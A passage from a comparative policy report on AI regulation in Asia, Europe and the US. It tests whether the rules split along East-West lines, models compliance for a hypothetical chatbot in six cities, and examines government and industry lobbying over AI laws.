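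The ministry mainly argues that India can deal with most harms from AI under existing laws, and that a new statute could slow innovation. According to EY's *AI governance guidelines*, the document says that India needs no AI-specific law "at this stage", so the government could still change its mind. Officials also want to combine law with technical tools, an approach they call "techno-legal". Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework* reports that institutions such as the Indian Institutes of Technology receive public money to develop software that detects deepfakes and protects privacy.

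India's position on a general AI law has hardly changed since April 2023, when the government told parliament that it was not considering one. The government wavered in March 2024, when the ministry advised companies to get permission before offering untested AI models to the public, but the ministry dropped the demand two weeks later.

### India's rules on synthetic content

India is much stricter about what appears on social media. On 10 February 2026 the ministry amended its binding rules for online platforms to cover deepfakes and other synthetic content. Platforms must make sure such content carries a label and information about its origin, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. Nobody may remove or hide the labels.

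Platforms in India now have three hours, down from 36, to take down content when the authorities ask them to. The authorities can order the removal of anything illegal under Indian law, including laws on national security and public order, DW reported. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its legal protection against liability for what its users post, which could cost a large social network far more than a South Korean fine.

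Three hours is very little time to find out whether a video is fake or an order is lawful. A platform that risks losing its protection has good reason to delete content before checking it, so it may remove satire and political criticism along with harmful deepfakes.

India's government moved quickly. It consulted the public on a draft in October 2025 but gave platforms only ten days to comply with the final version, according to Obhan in *India's New Deepfake Regulation*. The rules took effect on 20 February 2026, during an international AI summit in New Delhi. They came after China's labelling rules but before the EU's.

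### Which side of the line?

The three countries fall on different sides of the line that commentators drew in 2023, depending on the feature.

| Feature | South Korea | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | Yes | Yes, mainly to promote AI | No |
| AI-specific duties for uses such as lending | Binding | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Duties for the most capable models | Binding | Voluntary; binding duties planned | Voluntary |
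| Labels on synthetic content | Binding | Voluntary | Binding |
| Penalties under the AI rules | Small fines, on hold until at least January 2027 | None yet; planned | Platforms can lose protection from liability |

South Korea resembles the EU in having a binding AI law. Companies that sell loan-scoring software already have legal duties under that law, while the EU has postponed its equivalent duties. But South Korea is much closer to Japan in how much a company stands to lose.

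Japan has a general AI law, so counting statutes alone would put it on the Western side. But the law relies on advice and publicity, which is what people meant by an Asian approach in 2023. The planned amendment would bring Japan closer to California by imposing binding duties on frontier developers and adding few new rules for anyone else.

India has no general AI law, but neither do Britain or the US federal government, so the lack of one does not separate East from West. India's rules on synthetic content are binding, like those of the EU and China, and its three-hour deadline is closer to China's control of online content than to a hands-off policy.

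## Do the rules, compared side by side, split into East and West?

The rules do not split into East and West, at least on the five basic features of AI law in the table below. The EU and South Korea match on all five, and the US federal government, Britain, Singapore and Japan all match one another. On average, two Eastern or two Western jurisdictions differ more than an Eastern and a Western one.

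The table shows the law in force on 5 December 2026, so voluntary guidance, drafts and postponed duties count as No. The coding rules are:

- Binding general AI law: a statute on AI covers many sectors and gives companies duties that an authority can enforce.
- Check before release: a company must complete an assessment, filing or notification before it launches certain AI products. Notices about frontier models belong in the next column.
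- Frontier duties: developers of the most capable models have binding duties because of those models' abilities or the computing power used to train them.
- Labelling: companies must label or mark AI-generated content, and the duty is not limited to one sector.
- AI fines: the law lets an authority fine a company for breaking a duty that applies only to AI, even if a broader law sets the amount.

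| Jurisdiction | Binding general AI law | Check before release | Frontier duties | Labelling | AI fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US federal level | No | No | No | No | No |
| Britain | No | No | No | No | No |
| China | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vietnam | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Singapore | No | No | No | No | No |
| South Korea | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
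| Japan | No | No | No | No | No |

Some entries were hard to decide. The EU gets a No for checks before release because its conformity assessments do not start until December 2027. South Korea gets a Yes for fines because its statute provides for them, although the ministry has promised not to impose any yet. Vietnam's AI law leaves it to the government to set fines, and the government had no clearly applicable ones in force. Japan's general law gives companies no duties that an authority can enforce.

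### Counting the differences

The distance between two jurisdictions is the number of columns in which their entries differ, from zero to five. The eight rows contain only four patterns. The EU and South Korea share one, and differ from the four all-No jurisdictions in four columns. China and Vietnam each differ from all six of those jurisdictions in three columns, and from each other in two.

The rules don't split into East and West. If they did, the last column of the next table would have the highest numbers, but it has the lowest in every row.

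| Jurisdictions included | Average distance within the West | Within the East | Across the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Without South Korea | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Without China | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Without either | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Leaving out South Korea makes the East look more uniform, because South Korea's rules differ greatly from Singapore's and Japan's. Leaving out China hardly changes the differences within the East but narrows the gap between East and West. The borderline ratings also matter little. If the EU's postponed assessments counted as a Yes, the average within the West would rise to 3.3 and the average between East and West would stay at 2.3. If South Korea's suspended fines counted as a No, the average within the East would fall to 2.6 and the average between East and West to 2.2.

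This comparison is an illustration based on few cases, and it cannot prove that no divide exists. The Western average rests on three pairs. The five columns have equal weight, though a duty to test frontier models may matter more than a duty to label pictures, and other columns could give a different result. Rules marked Yes also differ in strictness. South Korea and the EU both have frontier duties, but Schwab and colleagues found that, of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only the EU imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. The US row leaves out state laws, which would make the United States look more like the EU.

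The pattern also fails the second condition for a divide, because it has not lasted. When Reuters published its story in October 2023, only China would have had any Yes entries in the table. It already had a filing procedure, a labelling duty and fines, while the EU was still negotiating its law. Eleven of the fourteen Yes entries date from after the story.

More changes are likely. The EU's assessments are due in December 2027, and Japan's planned bill would add frontier duties and penalties. If both took effect and nothing else changed, the average distance would be 3.3 within the West, 3.0 within the East and 2.5 between the two.

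### One chatbot in six cities

Suppose a company with a local office in each of six cities launches a public chatbot that also generates images. It trained the underlying model itself using 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but half the frontier threshold in California and South Korea.

The company faces the most requirements before launch in Shanghai, where it has to run the model through its bank of test questions, write a security self-assessment and complete a filing with the internet regulator. In Hanoi, the chatbot would probably be medium-risk because people could mistake its images for real ones. The company would prepare a file on the system, notify the ministry through the portal and automatically receive an identification code.

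The EU does not require the company to get permission, but it does impose duties related to the model. The European Commission's *Article 52*, as amended, requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the systemic-risk condition or the company learns that it will. The company must also evaluate the model, keep it secure and reduce severe risks. Because the chatbot makes images, it needs reasonable safeguards against sexual images of children or of people who have not consented.

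In San Francisco, the model is too small for California's frontier law, although another state law requires the company to publish a summary of its training data. In Seoul, the company must consider whether its product is high-impact, which a general chatbot normally is not. Singapore requires no AI-specific step before launch. It offers voluntary advice on testing, and its personal data law applies as it would to any other product.

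At launch, the cities are more alike:

- Brussels: the company must tell users that they are dealing with AI, at the latest when they first interact with it, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. It must also put machine-readable marks in what the chatbot produces.
- Shanghai: images need both a visible label and a hidden one.
- Hanoi: users must be able to recognise that they are dealing with AI, and images need machine-readable marks.
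- Seoul: the company must tell users about the AI in advance and label its output, with an easily recognisable label on realistic fakes.
- San Francisco: California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks in images if the service has more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment set 2 August 2026 as its starting date.
- Singapore: no general labelling duty applies.

A single marking system could therefore cover much of what five of the six cities require, though the company would have to adapt it to China's mandatory technical standard.

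Suppose a user gets the chatbot to help shut down a hospital's computers. In Vietnam, the company has 72 hours to make a first report if the incident is urgent. In the EU, it must report to the AI Office "without undue delay". Schwab and colleagues note that the AI Act sets no fixed deadline for this duty, though the voluntary Code of Practice gives its signatories a schedule. In China, the generative AI rule requires the company to stop unlawful output, correct the model and report to the authorities.

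Schwab and colleagues found that South Korea's AI law and its decree create no channel for reporting serious incidents. The country's financial supervisor asks banks and other financial companies to report them, but its guidelines are voluntary. In mid-2026 the government was consulting on a draft notice for frontier developers that might partly close this gap. Singapore's framework for generative AI envisages incident reporting, but AI providers have no duty to report under it yet. Singapore's data protection law could still require a report if personal data leaked.

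California's frontier law would not require a report, because the model is below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If the model were above it, the company would have 15 days to report, or 24 hours in an emergency. South Korea's frontier duties would also apply, and the US government might ask for time to test the model before release. The company's preparations in the EU, China, Vietnam and Singapore would change much less.

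Shanghai has the most demanding requirements before launch and Singapore the least demanding, yet both are in the East. A model's size and the kind of content it produces are better guides for a company planning its compliance work than whether a city is in the East or West.

### What larger comparisons have found

Studies of more countries also find mixed groups, but few of them measure how strict the rules are.

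*How countries write their AI futures* uses text analysis to score the latest national AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes, including ethics, regulation, growth and public services, and then groups countries with similar profiles. China is in a group with India, Japan and Singapore, which slightly supports the idea of an Eastern bloc, but that group also includes Argentina, Estonia, Greece, Lithuania and Peru. South Korea and Malaysia are in another group with France and Germany, and the United States is in a third with Britain, Sweden, Bangladesh and Brazil.

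These groups depend on which document represents each country. The study used the July 2025 AI Action Plan for the United States. According to the study, using the White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations instead would change the country's position on the map.

Schwab and colleagues come closer to measuring legal duties. Five researchers read laws, guidance and strategies from their twenty jurisdictions and found 101 documents with rules or definitions relevant to general-purpose models. They coded each provision in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

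Sixteen of the twenty governments address at least three of the four areas, so governments in every region are working on similar problems. Their rules differ in legal force. Only the EU has binding, cross-sector rules in all four areas, while Japan and Kenya cover all four without any binding law. Only the EU and South Korea use a measure of capability, such as computing power, to decide which models their rules cover, and this shared approach supports pairing them. Another fifteen rely on written descriptions of the technology or of what it produces.

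Of the 127 prohibitions in the same dataset, 90 target a use of AI, 24 target something a model can do, and 13 target a harmful result. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan account for more than half of the bans on uses, so these bans are not specific to the West. Fifty-six percent of all the prohibitions specify no way to detect a breach.

This dataset can't be used to test the whole East-West divide because it leaves out the United States, China and Vietnam. Its categories come partly from the AI Act and from OECD and G7 documents, and the researchers acknowledge that this helps the EU score well. Categories based on China's rules would probably give more weight to content controls and filings.

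Another approach is to score the quality of each government's AI policy. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* proposes 25 criteria, with separate scores for a rule's legal force and its detail. On a five-point scale for legal force, the EU's and South Korea's AI laws would each get a 5, and Singapore's main AI framework would get a 2. Singapore could still score higher on how clearly it tells companies what to do. The framework has no complete country scores yet, so it cannot show whether Eastern and Western countries would score differently.

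A University of Turku legal comparison of the EU, the United States and China found that all three concentrate on riskier uses and are moving towards disclosure of AI-generated content, though in the United States this is happening mostly at the state level. The comparison attributes their differences to values, the structure of the technology industry and how each system of government works. The EU, for example, worries about the cost of compliance for small firms, while large technology companies have shaped American policy. These explanations are plausible, but three cases are too few to tell which of at least three causes matters most.

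Counting documents would be an even poorer test. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) collected 242 regulatory documents from 68 jurisdictions, but 45 of those jurisdictions had only one document each. Four North American jurisdictions supplied 95 documents, and eleven African ones supplied 13. The number of documents is also a poor guide to strictness, since the US federal government publishes a great deal about AI and still has five No entries. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) recommends comparing what the rules do instead, such as whether they apply before or after release and how authorities enforce them.

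Governments' approaches to AI varied even before the AI Act. *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence* (Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster, 2022) examined policies from 22 countries and the EU and found considerable differences in the role governments planned to play.

### Does anything predict strictness better than region?

Income and legal tradition fit the eight jurisdictions better than region does, but neither reliably predicts a jurisdiction's rules. The Eastern jurisdictions average two Yes entries each and the Western ones 1.3, so the East has slightly more binding AI rules, the reverse of what commentators expected in 2023.

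The next table divides the same eight jurisdictions in four ways. A division that explained the rules well would have a low number in the first column and a high number in the second.

| Division | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| East and West | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| High income and middle income | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Common law and other legal traditions | 2.2 | 2.8 |
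| The United States with its treaty allies, and the rest | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Income fits the table best, but the middle-income group consists only of China and Vietnam. They are also the only one-party communist states in the table, so the apparent effect of income may be an effect of the political system. China is also close to being a high-income country, since its national income per person in 2023 was $13,390, about $600 below the World Bank's threshold. Income doesn't explain the differences among the six richer jurisdictions, since two have four Yes entries and four have none.

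Income also appears to play a small role in a related area, laws against online misinformation. *Lawful but Awful* (2025) compared when countries passed their first such laws. Poorer countries tended to act earlier, but the link was weak at best. The study measured the timing of laws rather than their strictness, and governments have reasons to control online speech that do not apply to, say, loan software.

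Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, directly tested whether income helps explain countries' AI policies. They examined whether the United States, China, Germany, France, Singapore, India, Brazil and Russia each leave AI governance mainly to the central government or spread it among local governments, companies and others. They concluded that rich countries with strong AI research tend to spread it out. China and the United States had the most decentralised systems, and Russia had the most centralised.

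Sun and Chen's evidence for income is weaker than their conclusion suggests. High income accompanied decentralised governance with a consistency of 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it also accompanied centralised governance with a consistency of 0.85. Because high income usually goes with both outcomes, it cannot explain much about either. The combination of high income and strong research also failed when they applied a stricter threshold.

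A decentralised approach can still be strict. Sun and Chen measured decentralisation partly by counting local policies and openly released models, and China has many of both alongside its compulsory filings for chatbots. The study does show that China and the United States can look alike on a measure unrelated to region.

Legal tradition seems to explain the differences only in part. The US federal government, Britain and Singapore have common-law systems, in which judges develop much of the law through their decisions, and each has five No entries. But Japan, which has a codified legal system, also has five. Outside the table, the common-law states of California and New York have binding laws on frontier AI, and India, another common-law country, requires labels on synthetic content.

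State capacity did not predict which Southeast Asian governments would legislate, and it does not predict which governments have legislated here either. Britain, Singapore, the EU and South Korea all have skilled regulators, but only the EU and South Korea have a binding general AI law.

Capacity does help explain the contrast that started the debate. According to *Comparative Analysis of ASEAN AI Guide and EU AI Act*, ASEAN's secretariat has fewer than 400 staff, while the European Commission has more than 23,000. A secretariat that small could hardly supervise AI companies across ASEAN, even if member states gave it the power to make laws.

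China and Vietnam are the only jurisdictions in the table that require some companies to complete a filing or notification before launching an AI product. Their political systems may explain this, since both governments also control the media closely. But two cases are too few to establish a cause, and the EU is due to get a Yes in the same column once its postponed assessments begin.

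## How do governments lobby other regions over AI rules?

The EU tries to persuade Asian governments to adopt rules like its own. The United States uses diplomats and trade agreements to stop foreign rules from holding back American technology companies, while China offers training, technology and a larger role in international bodies. There is little evidence that any of these campaigns has changed an Asian AI law. American pressure has produced the most specific written promises, but these cover data and source code more than AI, and most were probably not yet binding in late 2026.

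### The EU's tour of Asia

In 2023 the EU and its member states sent officials to at least ten Asian countries, including India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the Philippines. The EU wanted its AI Act, then still a draft, to become a global benchmark like the GDPR. The Dutch minister van Huffelen hoped to see the EU's rules "copied, applicable and mirrored" elsewhere, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld, *EU's AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*. Among other things, the EU wanted technology companies to disclose AI-generated content and their use of copyrighted material.

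The EU relied on persuasion. Its industry chief, Thierry Breton, travelled to South Korea and Japan and predicted that their rules would end up close to Europe's "because we share the same values". Seven people close to the talks said the response was lukewarm. Singapore preferred to see how the technology developed before adapting its rules, and officials there and in the Philippines worried that hasty regulation would stifle innovation. Japan hoped AI would help its economy grow and leaned towards softer rules.

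After meeting Breton, a South Korean official said the government would keep talking to the EU but was more interested in the G7's work. Since most G7 members are Western, South Korea was choosing between two Western-led efforts rather than turning away from the West.

The EU already had non-binding "digital partnerships" with Japan, South Korea and Singapore for regular talks on technology. It has since added trade agreements, including a digital trade agreement signed with Singapore in May 2025 that protects data flows and restricts demands for source code. The agreement does not require Singapore to adopt anything like the AI Act.

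A broader trade agreement between the EU and Indonesia was in legal review in November 2026. Antara News' *US tariffs accelerate Indonesia-EU trade deal, Airlangga says* (2026) reported that changes in American tariffs had sped it up, so American pressure has brought Indonesia closer to the EU in trade. Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, mentioned trade volumes, palm oil and nickel when he described the agreement's next steps, but not AI regulation.

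The EU's argument is also weaker than it was in 2023, because it would now be asking Asian governments to copy requirements for high-risk systems that it has postponed at home.

### The February 2026 cable

On 18 February 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, signed a cable ordering American diplomats to oppose foreign restrictions on how technology companies handle people's data. Some of these restrictions require companies to store data within the country, and others limit transfers abroad. The cable argued that the restrictions would "limit Artificial Intelligence (AI) and cloud services", raise costs and help governments censor people, according to a Reuters report in CP24's *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives*.

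The cable required diplomats to track new proposals, use the talking points supplied and promote the Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum, which supports data flows between countries. The United States, Mexico, Canada, Australia, Japan and others founded the forum in 2022. Washington is offering it as an alternative to stricter data rules, and Japan's membership is a further sign that alliances on digital policy do not follow an East-West line.

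Europe was a main target. The cable gave the GDPR as an example of an "unnecessarily burdensome" law. In 2025, Rubio had also told diplomats to build opposition to the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large social networks remove illegal content. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud computing expert, said the previous American administration had tried to win over European customers, while the current one was demanding that Europeans disregard their own privacy rules.

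In *The Logic of Access in US Digital Policy and Diplomacy* (2026), Enriquez and Chen connect this campaign with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. They argue that Washington wants unrestricted access to technology for itself and to foreign markets for American companies. This would explain why the administration pressures an AI company at home while defending the industry abroad.

The cable was about data laws, so it would not apply to a foreign rule against biased hiring software, for example, unless the rule also restricted data. Trump's rejection of robust regulation in November 2026 was much broader, but it included no specific requests.

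### What the trade agreements say

The United States has more leverage in trade talks, where it can offer or threaten tariffs. Under its Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, the other country lowers barriers to American goods and services and usually gets a ceiling on US tariffs or some exemptions. By August 2026 the United States had published ten agreements, including those with Malaysia and Indonesia, but Vietnam had only a framework for further talks, according to Tuoi Tre News' *US-Vietnam trade talks* (2026).

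The table shows the main digital commitments. They come from the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) and the Office of the US Trade Representative's fact sheet *The United States and Viet Nam Reach a Framework for an Agreement*.

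| Subject | Malaysia | Indonesia | Vietnam (framework) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data transfers | Must ensure transfers "across trusted borders, with appropriate protections" | Similar duty, and must recognise US data protection as adequate | Affirmed that it "does not require licenses for cross-border data transfers" |
| Source code and proprietary knowledge | May not demand access "as a condition for doing business", with several exceptions | Same rule, with fewer exceptions | Nothing agreed |
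| New digital trade agreements that jeopardise "essential U.S. interests" | Must "consult with" the United States first | Must "communicate with" the United States first | Nothing agreed |

None of these digital clauses mentions AI, but they could still limit AI laws. Suppose Malaysia's planned AI bill required foreign developers to give a regulator their model for testing before launch. The agreement forbids Malaysia from requiring American companies to hand over source code or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of entering its market. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, would probably count as proprietary knowledge. Malaysia would be less likely to breach the agreement if it required developers to run the tests themselves and report the results.

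Both agreements let a regulator demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a specific investigation or inspection. In *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered*, the campaign group Public Citizen objects that Indonesian authorities cannot review algorithms as a condition for market access, and that this makes AI systems harder to hold to account. The objection fairly describes routine checks before launch but leaves out the exception for investigations. For instance, officials could examine a lending system's code after complaints of discrimination. It is less clear that they could demand the system's weights, because the exception does not mention them.

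Malaysia obtained more exceptions than Indonesia. It can require access to software used in critical infrastructure and take measures to keep its financial system sound, so its central bank has more freedom to supervise AI in banks. A footnote also affirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest.

Indonesia gave up more on data. An annex, also in the text published by the World Trade Institute, obliges it to recognise the United States as "a country or jurisdiction that provides adequate data protection". A regulator would normally decide this after studying American law, but the agreement settles it in advance. The EU also recognised American data protection, in 2023, but only for companies that join a certification scheme.

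Experts and industry groups warned that Indonesia was narrowing its freedom to regulate data and digital platforms, according to The Jakarta Post's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (2026). Indonesia's trade agreement with the United States also bars it from requiring American platforms to support local news organisations by paying for licences or sharing profits or user data. Malaysia similarly promised not to require American social media platforms and cloud providers to pay into a domestic fund, according to a joint statement published by its trade ministry, MITI.

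A clause on medical devices could affect AI more directly than any of the digital clauses. It requires Indonesia to accept approval by the US Food and Drug Administration as sufficient evidence that an American-made device meets Indonesian requirements. If the clause covers diagnostic AI, Indonesia could not require tests on Indonesian patients before allowing the software's sale, even if the company had tested it mainly on Americans.

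### Are the agreements in force?

The agreements with Malaysia and Indonesia were probably not in force in late November 2026. The Malaysian agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments certify in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, and the Indonesian one after 90 days, unless the governments choose another date.

On 20 February 2026, one day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs did not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The ruling added to the uncertainty because both countries had accepted the agreements partly to secure a 19 percent rate under that law.

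Malaysia, which had signed in October 2025 but not ratified, reacted most strongly. In mid-March its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement "null and void". Within two days the government backed away from this statement and then confirmed it, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. But RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) noted that neither side had given formal written notice of termination.

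The clauses on data and source code may have survived the ruling. Tham Siew Yean argues in FULCRUM's *Malaysia-US Agreement on Reciprocal Tariffs* that the non-tariff provisions never depended on the emergency powers law and so arguably remain intact. Even so, they will not bind Malaysia unless the agreement enters into force.

Indonesia continued with its agreement. In August, the government aimed to complete the process by the end of the year (Ariesta, 2026, *Tarif Resiprokal RI-AS Ditargetkan Selesai Tahun Ini, Kerja Paksa Kena 10 Persen*). In October, *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (Antara News, 2026) still described the agreement as "proposed".

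Washington has since found other legal grounds for tariffs. On 25 November 2026 it proposed additional tariffs of up to 18 percent on Malaysian goods because of excess industrial capacity. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that the rate could rise to as much as 25 percent if Washington finds Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Johari, who had declared the agreement void in March, cited it to argue that total tariffs should not exceed 19 percent. Both governments are using the agreement as a basis for bargaining, whatever its legal status.

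Vietnam is still negotiating a trade agreement with the United States. Its $178 billion trade surplus with the United States in 2025 makes it especially vulnerable to tariffs. CSIS's *The Curious Case of the "America First" Trade Policy in Vietnam* describes growing American pressure, including a delegation to Hanoi in May 2026 and an unusual listing of Vietnam for intellectual property problems, which could lead to further tariffs. Business representatives hoped for an agreement in December, when Vietnam's leader was due to attend a G20 summit in Florida, according to The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026). The agreement's digital clauses could matter more than those in Malaysia's or Indonesia's agreements, because Vietnam already has a binding AI law.

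### China's offers

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, a week after Reuters reported on ASEAN's draft AI guide. The initiative says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and calls for a stronger voice for developing countries. It supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk. It does not call on other governments to adopt China's own rules, such as compulsory filing for chatbots.

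China followed the initiative with practical offers. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. That September China promised to hold ten training programmes and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. These offers appeal to governments with few AI specialists, but a government that co-sponsors a resolution on training does not necessarily want Chinese-style regulation.

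In Southeast Asia, China also works through trade. It signed an upgraded free trade agreement with ASEAN in Kuala Lumpur on 28 October 2025, with new provisions on the digital economy. Malaysia had signed its agreement with the United States there two days earlier. Malaysia evidently did not see that agreement's promise to consult on digital trade agreements as a reason to avoid one with China, although the promise was not yet in force.

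China's freely downloadable models may give it more influence than its diplomacy. A ministry or start-up that cannot afford to train a large model can adapt a Chinese one and run it on its own computers, which also keeps sensitive data in the country. But these models may carry the political limits that Yaqiu Wang described, and China's draft export controls could restrict later models.

American officials see a more deliberate strategy. In his cable, Rubio accused China of "bundling enticing technology infrastructure projects with restrictive data policies" to gain influence and access to data for surveillance, but gave little further detail. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that it was not familiar with the cable and that China attached great importance to data security.

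Chinese diplomacy is harder to judge by its effect on other countries' laws, because China mostly asks for support in international bodies, including WAICO, its new AI organisation. A government can also accept Chinese training and AI models without changing its own rules.

### Did lobbying change any laws?

Showing that lobbying changed a law requires a dated request, a later text that is closer to what was requested, and reasons to think the government would not have made the change anyway. An earlier draft helps a great deal because it shows what the government wanted before it heard the request.

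The clearest example concerns forced labour rather than AI. In March 2026 the United States began investigating whether 60 economies, including Vietnam, banned imports made with forced labour. Vietnam issued a decree with such a ban on 22 July, two days before the resulting tariffs began, but still received a tariff of 12.5 percent. American pressure very probably affected at least the timing of the decree, because the United States had made a specific request and the threatened tariffs had a start date.

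The evidence on AI laws is much weaker:

| Possible influence | What happened | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| EU on South Korea | After Breton's 2023 visit, parliament passed a law with many European features | A parliamentary subcommittee had approved an AI bill in February 2023, before the visit |
| EU on Japan | Breton visited Japan too, but its 2025 law imposed no binding duties on companies | Japan wanted to promote AI and already preferred softer rules |
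| EU on Vietnam | Vietnam borrowed risk classes and conformity assessments | Lawmakers can copy a published law without anyone lobbying them |
| United States on Vietnam | The final law dropped duties for general-purpose models and fines based on turnover | Vietnam wanted to build up its own AI industry |

South Korea and Japan both had digital partnerships with the EU and received the same senior visitor, but only South Korea passed a law resembling the AI Act. European diplomacy may have contributed to that law, but domestic politics seems to have mattered more.

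The timing of the changes to Vietnam's AI law could suggest American influence. The government published the stricter draft in September 2025, agreed on the trade framework with Washington in October and passed the softer law in December. But the published framework contains no request about AI and left most digital commitments for later. The International Trade Administration's *Vietnam Country Commercial Guide* covers Vietnam's AI and digital technology rules, which shows that US officials were following the subject but not that they asked for these changes. Records of the negotiations or the drafting could settle the question.

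Dates can also rule out an explanation. A request from the American trade association CCIA (2026) for an 18-month moratorium cannot explain why Vietnam's law gives some existing systems an 18-month transition period. The association made the request on 27 February 2026, more than two months after the National Assembly had passed the law. Rubio's cable cannot explain why the European Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act either, because the Commission did so three months before he signed it. Earlier American pressure might have contributed, but the EU also had domestic reasons for the delay.

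Indonesia's data rules provide better evidence of American influence, because the American request is part of the signed trade agreement and a minister has begun to explain how Indonesia will carry it out. Indonesia's data protection law makes transfers abroad depend partly on how well the receiving country protects data, and the agreement commits Indonesia to judging American protections favourably (Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates*). Eight days after the signing, the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, said that transfers under the agreement did not have to wait for the planned data protection agency, because the government could assess the other country's safeguards itself (VOI's *ART Data Transfer Indonesia-US Does Not Need to Wait for PDP Institutions*).

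### Pressure in opposite directions

The EU is asking Asian governments to place more duties on companies that develop or use AI, while the United States is asking them for fewer restrictions on its technology companies. Both are Western, so an Asian government that adopts strict rules may please the EU and annoy the United States, and its decision reveals little about whether it is siding with the East or the West.

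EU and American demands are sometimes compatible. Both the EU and the United States use trade agreements to protect data flows and source code. Vietnam has European-style risk classes for AI and has also told Washington that it does not require licences for data transfers. The American clauses do not prevent a government from requiring labels on AI-generated images, as long as the rule treats American and other companies alike.

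Data protection rules are harder to reconcile. Before the EU allows free transfers of personal data to a country, it checks whether the data would stay protected if sent on elsewhere. Indonesia may later find it harder to pass this check if it lets personal data flow to any American company.

The next test of American influence may come in Malaysia. The government plans to present its AI Governance Bill early in 2027, and Washington expects to set its final tariff rates in the first quarter. If the United States objects to provisions in a published draft and Malaysia then weakens them, the link between the objection and the change will be easier to trace than it was in Vietnam.

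## What have technology companies lobbied for in Asia and Europe?

Technology companies have mainly asked for more time to comply with AI laws, narrower definitions of high-risk AI, and rules that accept international standards. Vietnam, where their requests are easiest to compare with the results, met several of them in 2025 and 2026 but did not suspend its AI law. An American trade association then cited delays in the EU and South Korea as examples for Vietnam to follow.

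### Early access to the ASEAN Guide

In 2023 ASEAN sent technology companies a confidential draft of its AI governance guide. Reuters named three recipients, Meta, IBM and Google, all among what LSE's *Southeast Asia Artificial Intelligence Governance Guide in Formation* (2024) calls "leading American technology companies". The list was incomplete, so companies from other countries may also have received the draft.

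IBM had a practical reason to welcome the draft's similarity to the voluntary American framework, because a company already following the framework would have had little to change. Other technology executives liked the draft because it limited the compliance burden in a region where local laws were already complex. Meta and Google did not comment.

The companies' feedback cannot explain why the guide is voluntary, because the draft they received was already voluntary. They may have influenced the details.

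American companies stayed involved after ASEAN published the guide. The US-ASEAN Business Council, a business association, planned to approach policymakers in several forums, including the negotiating rounds for the digital treaty that ASEAN signed in November 2026, according to its *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide AI Governance and Ethics*. The council's *Policy Brief on AI* (2025) called for harmonised AI policy across the region. The council argued that few ASEAN members had a single agency in charge of AI, so different ministries could issue conflicting rules. Harmonised rules would save companies money whether strict or light, so this request alone does not show which kind the council wanted.

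### Vietnam's draft law

Business groups disagreed about Vietnam's draft AI law. On 15 October 2025, a National Assembly committee, the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry held a workshop on it. Dau Anh Tuan, the chamber's deputy secretary-general, told participants, "Legal rigidity will stifle creativity" (Song Hà, 2025, *Vietnam's AI law*).

At this workshop, the Vietnamese chamber asked for flexible rules, while the European Chamber of Commerce in Vietnam (EuroCham) wanted the law to be broader in some respects. EuroCham suggested covering AI projects that were not yet on the market, protecting children specifically and adding duties for users. It also asked for a clearer definition of high-risk systems. The final law covers research and development and bans the use of AI to exploit children in order to harm them, though EuroCham's suggestions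 may not be the reason for either provision.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) filed comments five days later. Its members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and European companies such as SAP and Dassault Systèmes. BSA (2025) asked the ministry to concentrate duties on high-risk systems, distinguish between AI developers and users, and leave enough time between publishing the detailed rules and applying them. It also wanted Vietnam to drop requirements to store data within the country.

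The government met the request on data within five weeks. A new draft no longer required foreign providers of high-risk systems to store data in Vietnam, as MLex's *Vietnam removes data localization requirements in new draft AI law* (2025) reported on 25 November. It also removed a registration requirement for foreign providers and reduced the duties on general-purpose models, according to MLex's *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms*. The draft did contain revenue-based fines, which the companies may not have wanted and which the final law left out.

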